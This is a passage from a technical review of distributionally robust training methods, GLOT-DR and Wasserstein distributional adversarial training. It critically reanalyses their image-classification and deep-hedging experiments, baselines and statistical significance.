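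The method can also perturb the features inside the network instead of the pixels, as it does for domain adaptation. The derivation stays the same, but the radius ε is harder to interpret because a network that doubles the scale of its features halves the relative size of every perturbation.

### Global terms for new domains

For domain adaptation, the global term is a transport distance between a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images. Each image is represented by its features and the model's predicted probabilities, and the cost of matching a source image with a target image is

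d = (squared distance between features) + 0.5 · (distance between predictions)

Minimising the distance encourages the network to represent the two domains in the same way, so that a classifier trained on source labels also works on the target. Because the distance includes the predictions, matching two images adds more to it when the model assigns them to different classes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that DeepJDOT, an earlier domain-adaptation method, uses the same term, and they see the local term as the difference between the two methods. For semi-supervised learning, they use the same distance between the labelled and unlabelled data.

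In domain generalisation there are no target images to match, but every source image has a label. The global term therefore compares the sources with each other, one class at a time. For K source domains and M classes it is

r^g = Σ_m Σ_k (1/K) · W_d( P_km, P_m )

Here P_km is the distribution of features for class m in domain k, and P_m is the average of these distributions over the domains. Suppose the two domains are photos and sketches, and the features of all dogs are at 0 in photos and at 1 in sketches. The average distribution then has half its mass at each point. With squared distance as the cost, half of each domain's mass must move by 1 to match the average, at a cost of 0.5, so dogs contribute 0.5 to the sum. The contribution is zero only if dogs have the same features in both domains.

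With a single source domain, P_km and P_m are identical, so the term vanishes. GLOT-DR then has only its local term and classification loss, a version the paper calls LOT-DR.

In all these cases the global term depends only on clean images, as the theorem requires. Like SAT, GLOT-DR uses a smoothed transport distance. It estimates this distance with an additional network that has one hidden layer of 512 units. Unlike SAT, it does not subtract the smoothed distance between a batch and itself, so the estimate may not be lowest when the two groups are the same.

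### The global term for adversarial robustness

Adversarial training has no second domain or unlabelled data, so GLOT-DR treats the perturbed copies as the target domain. The global term becomes the transport distance between the B clean images and their Bn perturbed copies, again computed from features and predictions. It is meant to move the representations of perturbed images towards those of clean images with the same label.

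This version falls outside the theorem, because its global term depends on the perturbed copies. The general solution q* ∝ exp(κ r) still holds, but the global term no longer cancels. The correct density for the batch is

q*(Z' | Z) ∝ exp{ κ [ Σ_i Σ_{j≥1} ( α s(x_i, x'_ij) + ℓ(x'_ij, y_i) ) + β r^g(Z') ] }

The transport distance depends on all the copies at once. Moving one of them can change how the best coupling matches the others, so the density does not split into one factor per image. Sampling from the density would require a single search over all Bn copies, using the gradient of the transport distance at every step. The adversary would then also try to push the two groups apart, as in feature scattering.

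The sampler in the paper has no such gradient. It draws the copies from the local density, and the global term enters afterwards, in the training loss. This approach is workable, and SAT likewise generates ordinary attacks before it adds a transport term. But the copies no longer represent the worst case for the training loss, so the distributional-robustness derivation covers only the local term and the classification loss. How much this matters depends on β, and the paper doesn't give its value for this experiment.

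The matching cost, as printed, also assigns zero cost to matching images with different labels. It multiplies the distance between a clean image and a perturbed one by an indicator that is 1 if their labels agree and 0 if they differ. If no class makes up more than half of the batch, an optimal coupling can match every perturbed image with clean images of other classes, and the unsmoothed distance is zero for any network. Phan and colleagues clearly want the opposite, since they describe the term as moving each adversarial example towards clean examples of its own class. A very large cost for pairs with different labels would achieve that.

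## What the GLOT-DR experiments show

GLOT-DR has the best overall result in every table of *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, on all four of the tasks it was meant for. Phan and colleagues conclude that it "significantly outperforms" existing regularisation methods. Several of these leads shrink or disappear once one adds a baseline that the tables omit, or allows for the variation between training runs. The experiments also differ in which parts of the method they use:

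| Experiment | Network | Perturbed copies per image | Global term | Repeated accuracy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR images | four networks | 2 | no | none reported |
| MNIST to other digits | LeNet5 | 1, 2 or 4 | no | ten |
| PACS | AlexNet | 2 | yes | none reported |
| Office-31 | ResNet-50 | 1 to 16 in one test | yes | none reported |
| ImageCLEF-DA | ResNet-50 | not stated | yes | none reported |
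| Semi-supervised CIFAR-10 | ConvLarge | 1 to 8 | yes | none reported |
| Attacks on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | not stated | yes | none reported |

### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the CIFAR test images after fifteen kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The networks train only on undamaged images, so this is a domain-generalisation task with a single source. In this setting GLOT-DR reduces to LOT-DR, the version without a global term, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so the results do not test batch-level transport.

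The strongest baseline in their table is ME-ADA, from *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020). ME-ADA resembles WRM. It searches for perturbed images with a high cross-entropy and an uncertain prediction, penalizes transport at a fixed rate, and adds the images to the training set. Its loss depends only on the perturbed image, so it is a natural worst-case-only counterpart to LOT-DR.

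A stronger method is missing from the table. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tested the same four networks on the same two datasets. Accuracies on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, in that order, are:

| Network | ME-ADA | GLOT-DR | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 78.2%, 51.2% | 82.5%, 54.8% | 85.0%, 57.3% |
| DenseNet | 76.9%, 47.8% | 83.6%, 53.2% | 87.3%, 60.4% |
| WideResNet | 83.3%, 52.8% | 84.4%, 56.5% | 88.8%, 64.1% |
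| ResNeXt | 83.4%, 57.3% | 84.5%, 58.4% | 89.1%, 65.1% |
| Average | 80.5%, 52.3% | 83.7%, 55.7% | 87.5%, 61.7% |

GLOT-DR beats ME-ADA in all eight comparisons and loses to AugMix in all eight. The omission of AugMix from the baselines began with the ME-ADA paper. Six of its baseline columns are exactly the error rates of Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted from 100, but the paper leaves out their AugMix column. Phan and colleagues reprint the same six columns.

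AugMix applies random chains of operations such as rotation to an image and blends the results, leaving out any operation that overlaps with the test corruptions. Its loss is the clean cross-entropy plus a divergence between the predictions on the clean image and on two blended copies. So the best of the three methods compares each clean example with altered copies, but it generates those copies at random instead of using an adversary to search a Wasserstein ball for the worst case.

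An independent test in *NoisyMix* (2022) supports the AugMix figures. With a ResNet-18 and five random seeds, AugMix averaged 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 64.6% on CIFAR-100-C. The CIFAR-10-C results ranged from 88.1% to 89.3%. This 1.2-point range is about as large as GLOT-DR's 1.1-point lead over ME-ADA on WideResNet and ResNeXt, but much smaller than its leads of 4.3 and 6.7 points on the other two networks.

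Training length may also explain part of the lead. The ME-ADA experiments used 100 epochs for AllConvNet and WideResNet and 200 for the other two networks, whereas Phan and colleagues used 150 and 250, respectively.

It is also unclear how much the CIFAR-C runs used a pair loss, if at all. Phan and colleagues generated perturbed images only twice, at epochs 10 and 20, and added them to the training set. They contrast this with PACS, where they generated new perturbations and computed the local and global terms for every batch. If the contrast is exact, the comparison with the clean image helped to choose the CIFAR-C perturbations but was not part of the training loss.

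### Unfamiliar digits

The digit experiment worked the same way. A small network, LeNet5, trained on 10,000 MNIST images and then had to read house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on new backgrounds (MNIST-M), synthetic digits (SYN) and postal digits (USPS). Each figure is a mean over ten runs:

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.95% | 55.96% | 43.85% | 79.92% | 52.92% |
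| ME-ADA | 42.00% | 63.98% | 49.80% | 79.10% | 58.72% |
| GLOT-DR, 1 copy | 42.70% | 67.72% | 50.53% | 82.32% | 60.82% |
| GLOT-DR, 2 copies | 42.35% | 67.95% | 50.53% | 82.33% | 60.81% |
| GLOT-DR, 4 copies | 43.10% | 68.44% | 50.49% | 82.48% | 61.13% |

With four copies, GLOT-DR leads ME-ADA by 2.4 points, the best-supported result in the paper. Over ten runs each, the per-run averages have standard deviations of 0.79 points for GLOT-DR and 1.12 for ME-ADA. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.43 points, and the lead is more than five times that. Nearly all of the lead comes from MNIST-M and USPS.

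Phan and colleagues left out a variant of ME-ADA that uses a network with random weights. That variant's four accuracies average 59.3%, so GLOT-DR would still have led by 1.8 points.

In the digit experiments, going from one copy to four added 0.3 points, less than the standard error. Most of the gain came with a single copy, when the sampler is just gradient ascent. These results therefore support the way GLOT-DR chooses a perturbation, but they don't show a benefit from sampling a whole density.

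### Several labelled domains

PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. The network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. With three source styles, the global term is active.

GLOT-DR averaged 73.5%, ahead of MetaReg at 72.6% and ME-ADA at 72.2%. Phan and colleagues write that it outperforms the baselines in three of the four cases. Compared with each baseline separately, GLOT-DR scored higher than ten of the eleven on at least three styles, and higher than MetaReg on two. But compared with the best baseline for each style, it scored 0.4 points higher on sketches, the same on cartoons, 0.7 lower on photos and 3.7 lower on art. Five of the eleven baselines did better than GLOT-DR on art.

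MetaReg is a fairer comparison than ME-ADA because it and GLOT-DR's global term both require style labels for the training images, while ME-ADA does not. The ME-ADA paper lists the two kinds of method separately because style labels often help. GLOT-DR leads MetaReg by 0.9 points, with no repeated runs. The initial weights were 0.00003 for the global term and 50 for the local term, but the two terms are on different scales and Phan and colleagues did no ablation on PACS, so each term's contribution is unknown.

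### Unlabelled images from the target domain

Office-31 contains pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, webcams and digital SLR cameras. In each of six tasks, a ResNet-50 learns from labelled pictures in one domain and unlabelled pictures in another, then classifies the unlabelled pictures.

The main baseline is CDAN, from *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017). CDAN trains a second network to tell the two domains apart from the classifier's features and predictions, and trains the classifier so that this network fails. The same paper includes a variant, CDAN+E, that gives more weight to images with confident predictions. Phan and colleagues compare GLOT-DR with CDAN but not with CDAN+E.

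| Task | DeepJDOT | CDAN | CDAN+E | GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 88.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| SLR to webcam | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Webcam to SLR | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon to SLR | 88.2% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| SLR to Amazon | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 70.1% | 68.0% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| Published average | 86.2% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 87.8% |

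GLOT-DR's six accuracies average 87.5%, not 87.8%, which puts it about one point ahead of CDAN and slightly behind CDAN+E. DeepJDOT is the most informative baseline because it uses the same global term. GLOT-DR beats it on four tasks, by up to 7.3 points on Amazon to webcam, and loses on the two tasks with Amazon as the target.

The table also gives the wrong accuracies for two weaker baselines, DANN and JAN. It lists the ones that the CDAN paper gives for RTN and DANN, respectively. JAN's real average is 84.3%, not 82.2%. These errors don't change the order of the top methods.

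A later paper, *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), lists CDAN at 88.3% on Office-31 with the same kind of network, which is above GLOT-DR, and its best method at 91.8%. It also lists ordinary training without adaptation at 80.4%, compared with 76.1% in Phan and colleagues' results. A different training set-up can evidently change these averages by more than the gap between GLOT-DR and CDAN.

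On ImageCLEF-DA, which has three domains of 600 images each, GLOT-DR averaged 90.4%, compared with 89.7% for ETD, another transport-based method, and 87.1% for CDAN. CDAN+E, again absent from the table, reached 87.7%. GLOT-DR and ETD tie on two of the six tasks and differ by at most 0.2 points on two others. GLOT-DR's lead comes from the remaining two, where it scored 2.1 and 1.3 points higher, a difference of about 13 and 8 images.

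### Separating the local and global terms

The most useful ablation is on Office-31. Phan and colleagues removed each term in turn and also ran VAT, with its perturbations applied either to the pixels or to the features inside the network:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| VAT on pixels | 80.6% |
| VAT on features | 83% |
| Global term only (GOT-DR) | 84.3% |
| Local term only (LOT-DR) | 85.4% |
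| Both terms (GLOT-DR) | 87.8% |

Both terms contribute, the local one somewhat more. Adding the global term to the local one gains 2.4 points, and adding the local term to the global one gains 3.5. Alone, the global term adds 8.2 points to the unadapted network's 76.1% and the local term adds 9.3, but together they add only 11.7, so their effects overlap.

These figures call for some caution. Moving VAT from pixels to features also gained 2.4 points, as much as adding the global term, so where the perturbation acts matters about as much as whether there is batch-level transport. DeepJDOT, which uses the same transport term, has a published result 1.9 points above GOT-DR's 84.3%, so the local term might add less to a better-tuned global-only version.

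The number of copies mattered more here than on the digits. Accuracy rose for both LOT-DR and GLOT-DR as Phan and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 16. LOT-DR needed at least two copies to outperform GOT-DR.

Semi-supervised learning on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. The network had labels for 1,000 or 4,000 images. LOT-DR beat VAT by about 0.5 points with one copy, 1 point with two and 1.5 points with four, and the global term added about 1 point more. In a separate comparison, Phan and colleagues included the earlier method of Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, which samples perturbed copies in much the same way but has no global term:

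| Copies per image | VAT | Nguyen-Duc and colleagues | GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |

Extra copies do not improve VAT, but GLOT-DR gains 1.3 points when the number of copies increases from one to eight. GLOT-DR outperforms the earlier sampler by 0.9 to 2.2 points, roughly in line with the 1-point gain from the global term in the ablation.

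That point adds training time. LOT-DR took about as long per epoch as VAT, while GLOT-DR took about 25% longer, averaged over three timing runs. Phan and colleagues measured this only for semi-supervised learning, so the timings can't be used to compare GLOT-DR with PGD training or TRADES.

### Accuracy under attack

The adversarial robustness experiments use ResNet-18 for all models and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Phan and colleagues retrained the PGD and TRADES models for 110 epochs under the same settings as their own method.

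| Method | Natural | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack | B&B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.36% | 53.52% | 52.21% | 49.00% | 48.50% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 53.73% | 53.11% | 49.77% | 49.02% |
| SAT | 83.45% | 53.95% | 51.37% | 48.80% | 49.40% |
| ADT, Gaussian | 83.02% | – | 45.80% | 45.80% | 46.50% |
| ADT, second network | 84.11% | – | 46.10% | 44.50% | 45.83% |
| GLOT-DR | 84.13% | 54.13% | 53.18% | 49.94% | 49.40% |

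A test set is a sample, so each accuracy has a sampling error. For a true accuracy p and N test images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With N = 10,000, that is 0.5 percentage points for p near 0.5 and about 0.37 for natural accuracy near 84%.

GLOT-DR leads TRADES by 0.17 points under AutoAttack, which is 17 images, or a third of one standard error. Under 200-step PGD it leads by seven images. The two methods are equally robust as far as we can tell from this test, and Phan and colleagues say the same. GLOT-DR's leads over PGD training (0.94 points) and SAT (1.14 points) are larger than one standard error, which is about half a point. But a difference between two models includes the error of both, about 0.7 points if the errors are independent. Testing both models on the same images reduces this error by an amount that depends on how often they fail together. Only the leads over ADT,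 4.1 and 5.4 points, are clear however the error is calculated.

Results also vary with the random seed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD training on a similar network reached a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds. With that much variation, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.8 points, which is close to GLOT-DR's lead over PGD training. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the GLOT-DR paper contains similar evidence. When Phan and colleagues retrained PGD training and TRADES with the same settings as another group, AutoAttack accuracy was higher than that group had obtained, by 0.49 points for PGD training and by 0.71 points for TRADES. The TRADES difference is four times GLOT-DR's lead over TRADES.

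The evidence for GLOT-DR is stronger on natural accuracy, which is accuracy on clean images. GLOT-DR scores 2.5 points higher than TRADES at the same robustness. This lead is nearly five standard errors of the difference and far larger than the 0.2-point difference between the two TRADES runs. The 0.8-point lead over PGD training is weaker evidence because the two PGD training runs differ by just as much.

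It is unclear what produced the 2.5 points, because Phan and colleagues did no ablation for this task. Unlike TRADES, GLOT-DR trains on the cross-entropy of the perturbed copies, and it also has a symmetric KL term, a different sampler and a global term. One hint comes from SAT, which adds a batch-level transport term to PGD training. In this comparison, SAT scored 0.2 points below PGD training under AutoAttack, so it did not reproduce the three-point advantage that Bouniot and colleagues found with weaker attacks.

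GLOT-DR shows no sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy is 3.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under 200-step PGD, and the gap is about the same for PGD training and TRADES.

### Compared with current robust models

An AutoAttack accuracy of 49.94% is far from the best on CIFAR-10. The leading entry on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% natural accuracy. It is a much larger network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, still the highest figure in *VanillaBench* in July 2026. But RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second, because attacks adapted to its extra layers reduce its accuracy to 73.10%. The mean over the 98 robust models in *VanillaBench* is 53.44%.

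Most of that gap reflects network size and training data, which GLOT-DR was not designed to improve. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent defences that are closer in scale, and some of them reach only 48% to 50% under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10, which is still a larger network than ResNet-18. GLOT-DR's result is therefore respectable for a small network trained without extra data. Phan and colleagues tested only ResNet-18 against attacks, so it is unclear whether GLOT-DR would keep its advantage over TRADES in a large network trained with synthetic images.

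No independent group appears to have published a replication, and GLOT-DR has not become a standard baseline. *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness* (2023) cites it. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) applies Wasserstein robust training to the same corrupted CIFAR images, but it builds on and compares with the image-mixing methods Mixup, Manifold Mixup and NoisyMix rather than GLOT-DR.

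## Optimising over couplings by sensitivity analysis: the distributional version of TRADES

GLOT-DR gives every image its own ball, so the images don't share a budget. UDR keeps a shared budget but has to adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. Xingjian Bai, Guangyi He, Yifan Jiang and Jan Obłój instead calculate how fast the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows from zero. This calculation also gives a way for the adversary to divide a shared budget among the images without finding a multiplier. They used it to build attacks in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and to train networks in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025).

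### Which couplings the adversary may choose

In 2023, Bai and colleagues let the adversary choose any coupling whose first marginal is the clean data and whose second marginal lies in a Wasserstein ball around it. This set of couplings is too large for a pair loss. In the two-point example with a radius of 0.3, it includes the crossed pairing, which UDR's ball of triples excludes. Even at a radius of zero, the adversary could pair each clean image with a different clean image, and the loss would then penalise the model for giving a cat and a truck different predictions.

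Bai and colleagues call this set an equivalent form of UDR, but that is true only if no term of the loss depends on both x and x'. Their 2023 experiments use losses of that kind, so the slip does no damage there. In 2025, they limited the cost of the coupling itself:

Π_r(ε) = all π with first marginal P and ( E_π[ d(x, x')^r ] )^(1/r) ≤ ε

This is UDR's ball of triples in another notation. On it they put a loss of the TRADES type:

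min over θ of { E_P[ CE(f(x), y) ] + β · max over π in Π_r(ε) of E_π[ L(f(x), f(x')) ] }

Here d is the largest change to any pixel, and L compares two predictions. At order infinity, this is TRADES. Bai and colleagues choose order 2, which limits the root mean square size of the moves.

### How fast the worst-case loss rises

The expansion comes from Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. Their proof works directly with couplings, without the dual. For a fixed model with loss ℓ(x'), let V(ε) be the highest expected loss over Π_r(ε), so that V(0) is the clean loss.

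For a short move from x to x', the change in loss is roughly the dot product of the gradient and the move. Let g(x) be the largest rise in loss per unit of distance at x, so the move adds at most about g(x) · d(x, x') to the loss. If d is the largest pixel change, the loss rises most when every pixel changes by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, and g(x) is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives.

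Let s be the number with 1/r + 1/s = 1. Hölder's inequality gives

E_π[ g(x) · d(x, x') ] ≤ ( E_P[ g(x)^s ] )^(1/s) · ( E_π[ d(x, x')^r ] )^(1/r) ≤ Υε

where Υ = ( E_P[ g(x)^s ] )^(1/s). The adversary reaches this limit by moving each example in its best direction by

d(x, x') = ε · ( g(x) / Υ )^(s−1)

Therefore

V(ε) = V(0) + Υε + o(ε)

where o(ε) stands for an error that shrinks faster than ε. The slope Υ is a norm of the gradient sizes, taken across the dataset. It is their root mean square at order 2 and their plain average at order infinity. To make the argument exact, Bartl and colleagues follow the gradient along the whole line from x to x' and show that its difference from the gradient at x becomes negligible as ε shrinks.

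Suppose a dataset has two equally weighted examples with gradient sizes 1 and 3. At order 2, Υ is √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24, and the two budgets give:

| | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Move of the example with gradient size 1 | 0.45ε | ε |
| Move of the example with gradient size 3 | 1.34ε | ε |
| Rise in the mean loss | 2.24ε | 2ε |

With ε = 8/255, the order-2 adversary changes the pixels of one image by 3.6/255 and those of the other by 10.7/255. It gains 12% more than the pointwise adversary, but would gain nothing extra if the gradient sizes were equal.

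The earlier regression example, with prediction errors of 1 and 3, illustrates the expansion's accuracy. Its gradient sizes are 2 and 6, so Υ is 4.47. At a radius of 0.1, the expansion predicts a worst-case loss of 5.447, and the exact value is 5.457. At 0.5, it predicts 7.24, and the exact value is 7.49.

Bartl and colleagues also consider retraining the model against the adversary. If only one model has the lowest possible clean loss, retraining it lowers the worst-case loss by only o(ε). If several models share that clean loss, the worst-case loss after retraining has the smallest of their slopes at ε = 0. Robust training therefore gains little at very small radii, except by choosing among models with equal clean loss.

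### An attack with a separate step for each image

The formula for the moves turns into an iterative attack, which Bai and colleagues call W-PGD:

x' ← Π( x' + α · sign ∇ℓ(x') · ( g(x') / Υ )^(s−1) )

At order infinity the last factor is 1, which leaves ordinary PGD. At order 2 each image's step is proportional to the size of its gradient. The projection Π then shrinks all the perturbations by a common factor to bring the dataset back inside the Wasserstein ball. An exact projection would require finding the matching between clean and attacked images that minimises the transport distance. Bai and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance from each image to its own attacked copy. The result is never smaller than the true Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays inside the ball.

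A shared budget also changes which loss works best. Cross-entropy keeps a large gradient on images that the model already gets wrong, so the attack wastes budget on them. Bai and colleagues therefore adapt the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses. While an image is correctly classified, their version (ReDLR) equals

−( top score − second score ) / ( top score − third score )

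Once the image is misclassified, the loss is zero and the image attracts no further budget.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with the networks available on RobustBench, 60 for the maximum norm and 20 for the Euclidean norm. These are the average accuracies:

| Attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
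| Order 2, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Order 2, ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The worst order-2 attack must lower accuracy at least as much as any pointwise attack, but in three of the four results for cross-entropy and DLR, accuracy is higher than under AutoAttack. Those attacks were therefore much weaker than the worst case. ReDLR lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 14 points.

Pointwise robustness does not reliably predict distributional robustness. The RobustBench networks Chen2020Adversarial and Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack (51.6% and 51.1%), but their accuracies under the order-2 attack are 29.7% and 42.9%.

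Even the ReDLR figures may be too high, because ReDLR also rewards the attack for narrowing the margin of an image that never crosses the decision boundary. This uses up budget that the knapsack adversary of Ho-Nguyen and Wright would use on other images. No test suite comparable to AutoAttack existed for distributional attacks, and Bai and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work.

### Estimating accuracy from the slope

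The slope also gives a quick estimate of accuracy under attack. Let A be the clean accuracy, C the mean loss on correctly classified images and W the mean loss on misclassified ones. Suppose that an image's loss jumps from C to W when an attack flips its prediction. An attack that raises the mean loss by Υε can then flip at most a share Υε/(W − C) of the images, so

accuracy under attack ≥ A − Υε/(W − C), approximately

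With A = 90%, C = 0.2, W = 2.2 and Υε = 0.1, the estimate is 85%. A single step of the attack gives an upper bound. For a batch of 100 images, Bai and colleagues computed both in 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes.

The lower estimate is not a certificate, because at a pointwise budget of 8/255 it exceeded the accuracy that AutoAttack measured for some networks. Bai and colleagues explain that the linear expansion underestimates the worst-case loss at that budget.

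The step from C to W is a second weak point. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, it flips the prediction but raises the cross-entropy only from 0.67 to 0.71. An attack could therefore flip the predictions for many images near the boundary while barely raising the mean loss. The theorem rules this out by assuming that no allowed attack shifts the correctly classified images, taken as a group, by more than o(ε). Read literally, the assumption fails for almost any dataset, because an adversary can move all those images by ε without changing any prediction.

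Another theorem covers unseen data and relies on the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the true distribution. The bound on that distance falls as N^(−1/n) for N images with n values each. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so using 50,000 images instead of one lowers the bound by less than half a percent.

### Why the TRADES comparison has no slope

The expansion extends to a pair loss ℓ(x, x', y) if one takes the gradient with respect to x' at x' = x. For TRADES, that gradient is zero, which is why its usual attack starts from a noisy copy of x. The slope Υ is then also zero, so the formula for the moves gives 0/0.

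The worst case of the KL term is in fact of order ε². Under an order-2 budget,

E_π[ KL( f(x) ‖ f(x') ) ] ≤ ε² · sup over x, x' of { KL( f(x) ‖ f(x') ) / d(x, x')² }

where x runs over the clean examples. For a small radius, an adversary can come as close as it likes to this limit by spending the whole budget on one example, the one with the highest ratio. A literal order-2 version of TRADES would therefore train against changes to a single image. An expansion for this loss has to go beyond the first order, the subject of *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026).

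Bai and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking with ReDLR, which usually has a nonzero gradient at a correctly classified clean image. They say they use it because it makes a stronger distributional attack. But ReDLR compares the scores at x' with a class label, not with the full clean prediction. The 2025 paper writes it as a function of f(x) and f(x') without specifying whether the label is the true class or the class predicted at x. Either way, the algorithm compares full predictions only when it updates the parameters.

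### The fine-tuning algorithm

Training needs the slope for the whole dataset, and every parameter update changes it. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a sample and give each batch B its own budget,

ε_B = ε · Υ_B / Υ

where Υ_B is the root mean square of the gradient sizes within the batch. The average of Υ_B² over the batches is Υ², so the average of ε_B² is ε² and the batches together use exactly the intended budget. A batch with steeper losses gets a larger share.

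Each update has four steps:

1. Estimate Υ on a random 10% of the training set, and move the stored value towards the estimate at a rate η.
2. Draw a batch of 512 images and compute its budget.
3. Run 20 steps of the order-2 attack on the batch with the ReDLR loss.
4. Update the parameters with the gradient of CE(f(x), y) + β · CE(f(x), f(x')), where β = 6.

With 40,000 training images, step 1 needs 4,000 extra image gradients per batch, compared with about 10,000 for the attack itself. On networks fixed in advance, the batch-by-batch attack left accuracy 0 to 7 points higher than the full attack did, so working batch by batch weakens the adversary somewhat.

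Bai and colleagues apply the algorithm to networks that are already robust to pointwise attacks. They either reset the last layer and train only that, or add a little noise to all the weights and train the whole network. Training lasts at most 20 epochs.

### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

The experiments used five WideResNets from RobustBench. The original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee had been trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A third had been trained with additional real images, and the other two with 20 million synthetic images, for 200 and 2,400 epochs. Fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10. The attacks used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

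| Network | Clean | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Additional real images | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

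Accuracy under the order-2 attack rose for all five networks, by 7.5 and 9.7 points for the two without extra data. Natural accuracy fell for all five. The three networks with extra data lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points of pointwise robustness, although according to the abstract of the 2025 paper, fine-tuning maintains it. Bai and colleagues suggest that such networks may need training from scratch on an objective with both a pointwise and an order-2 term, which they did not try because of the computation required.

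The gain for the network with additional real images is too small to rely on. Only one of the eight settings tried on this network raised its order-2 accuracy. In the 2023 paper, the same network before fine-tuning had 48.5% accuracy under a 50-step order-2 attack. Running the attack for longer therefore lowers the measured accuracy by 2.5 points, more than twice the gain.

The best retraining method also depends on the network. For TRADES, retraining the last layer alone lowered order-2 accuracy to between 37.9% and 41.8%, while training all the layers raised it in all four settings. For the two networks with synthetic data, retraining the last layer worked best, and training all the layers at the higher learning rate cut order-2 accuracy to between 18% and 24%. The table shows the best setting for each network, apparently chosen by test accuracy, which would make the gains look slightly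 larger than they are.

The test attack closely resembles the training attack, and Bai and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack on the fine-tuned networks. Testing with a different attack matters for a TRADES-type loss because Li and colleagues found that TRADES can overfit to its own attack. Bai and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any network for the same 20 epochs with ordinary TRADES, or with an order-2 loss that depends only on x'. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the shared budget from that of extra training, or show whether the comparison with the clean prediction helps. The TRADES network's 2.9-point gain against pointwise attacks, which the method did not target, suggests that extra training accounts for some of the improvement.

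### Training strategies to hedge options

Guangyi He, with Sutter and Gonon, also applied the distributional attack outside image classification, in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025). The paper considers a trader who has sold an option and buys or sells the underlying share to offset the risk. In deep hedging, a neural network sets the trader's holdings at each date, and training minimises a measure of the trader's risk over simulated price paths. Price paths replace images, and the distance between two paths is their largest difference at any date.

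Most of the experiments use the Heston model, in which the share's volatility varies at random. The risk measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes. For a conventionally trained strategy, this risk was 1.93 without an attack and rose to 2.45 at a radius of 0.1, 4.58 at 0.3 and 8.07 at 0.5. At radii below 0.1, the attack changed the autocorrelation of the paths by less than 0.005, so a standard statistical check would hardly detect it.

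He and colleagues then trained strategies on the sum of the adversarial loss and a weighted clean loss. Their loss includes the clean paths, but no term compares a clean path with its attacked copy, so it is not a pair loss. They tested the strategies on a million new paths from the same model:

| Training paths | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, average over strategies | 6.21 | 2.86 |
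| 5,000, worst strategy | 10.62 | 3.60 |
| 100,000, average over strategies | about 1.95 | about 1.95 |

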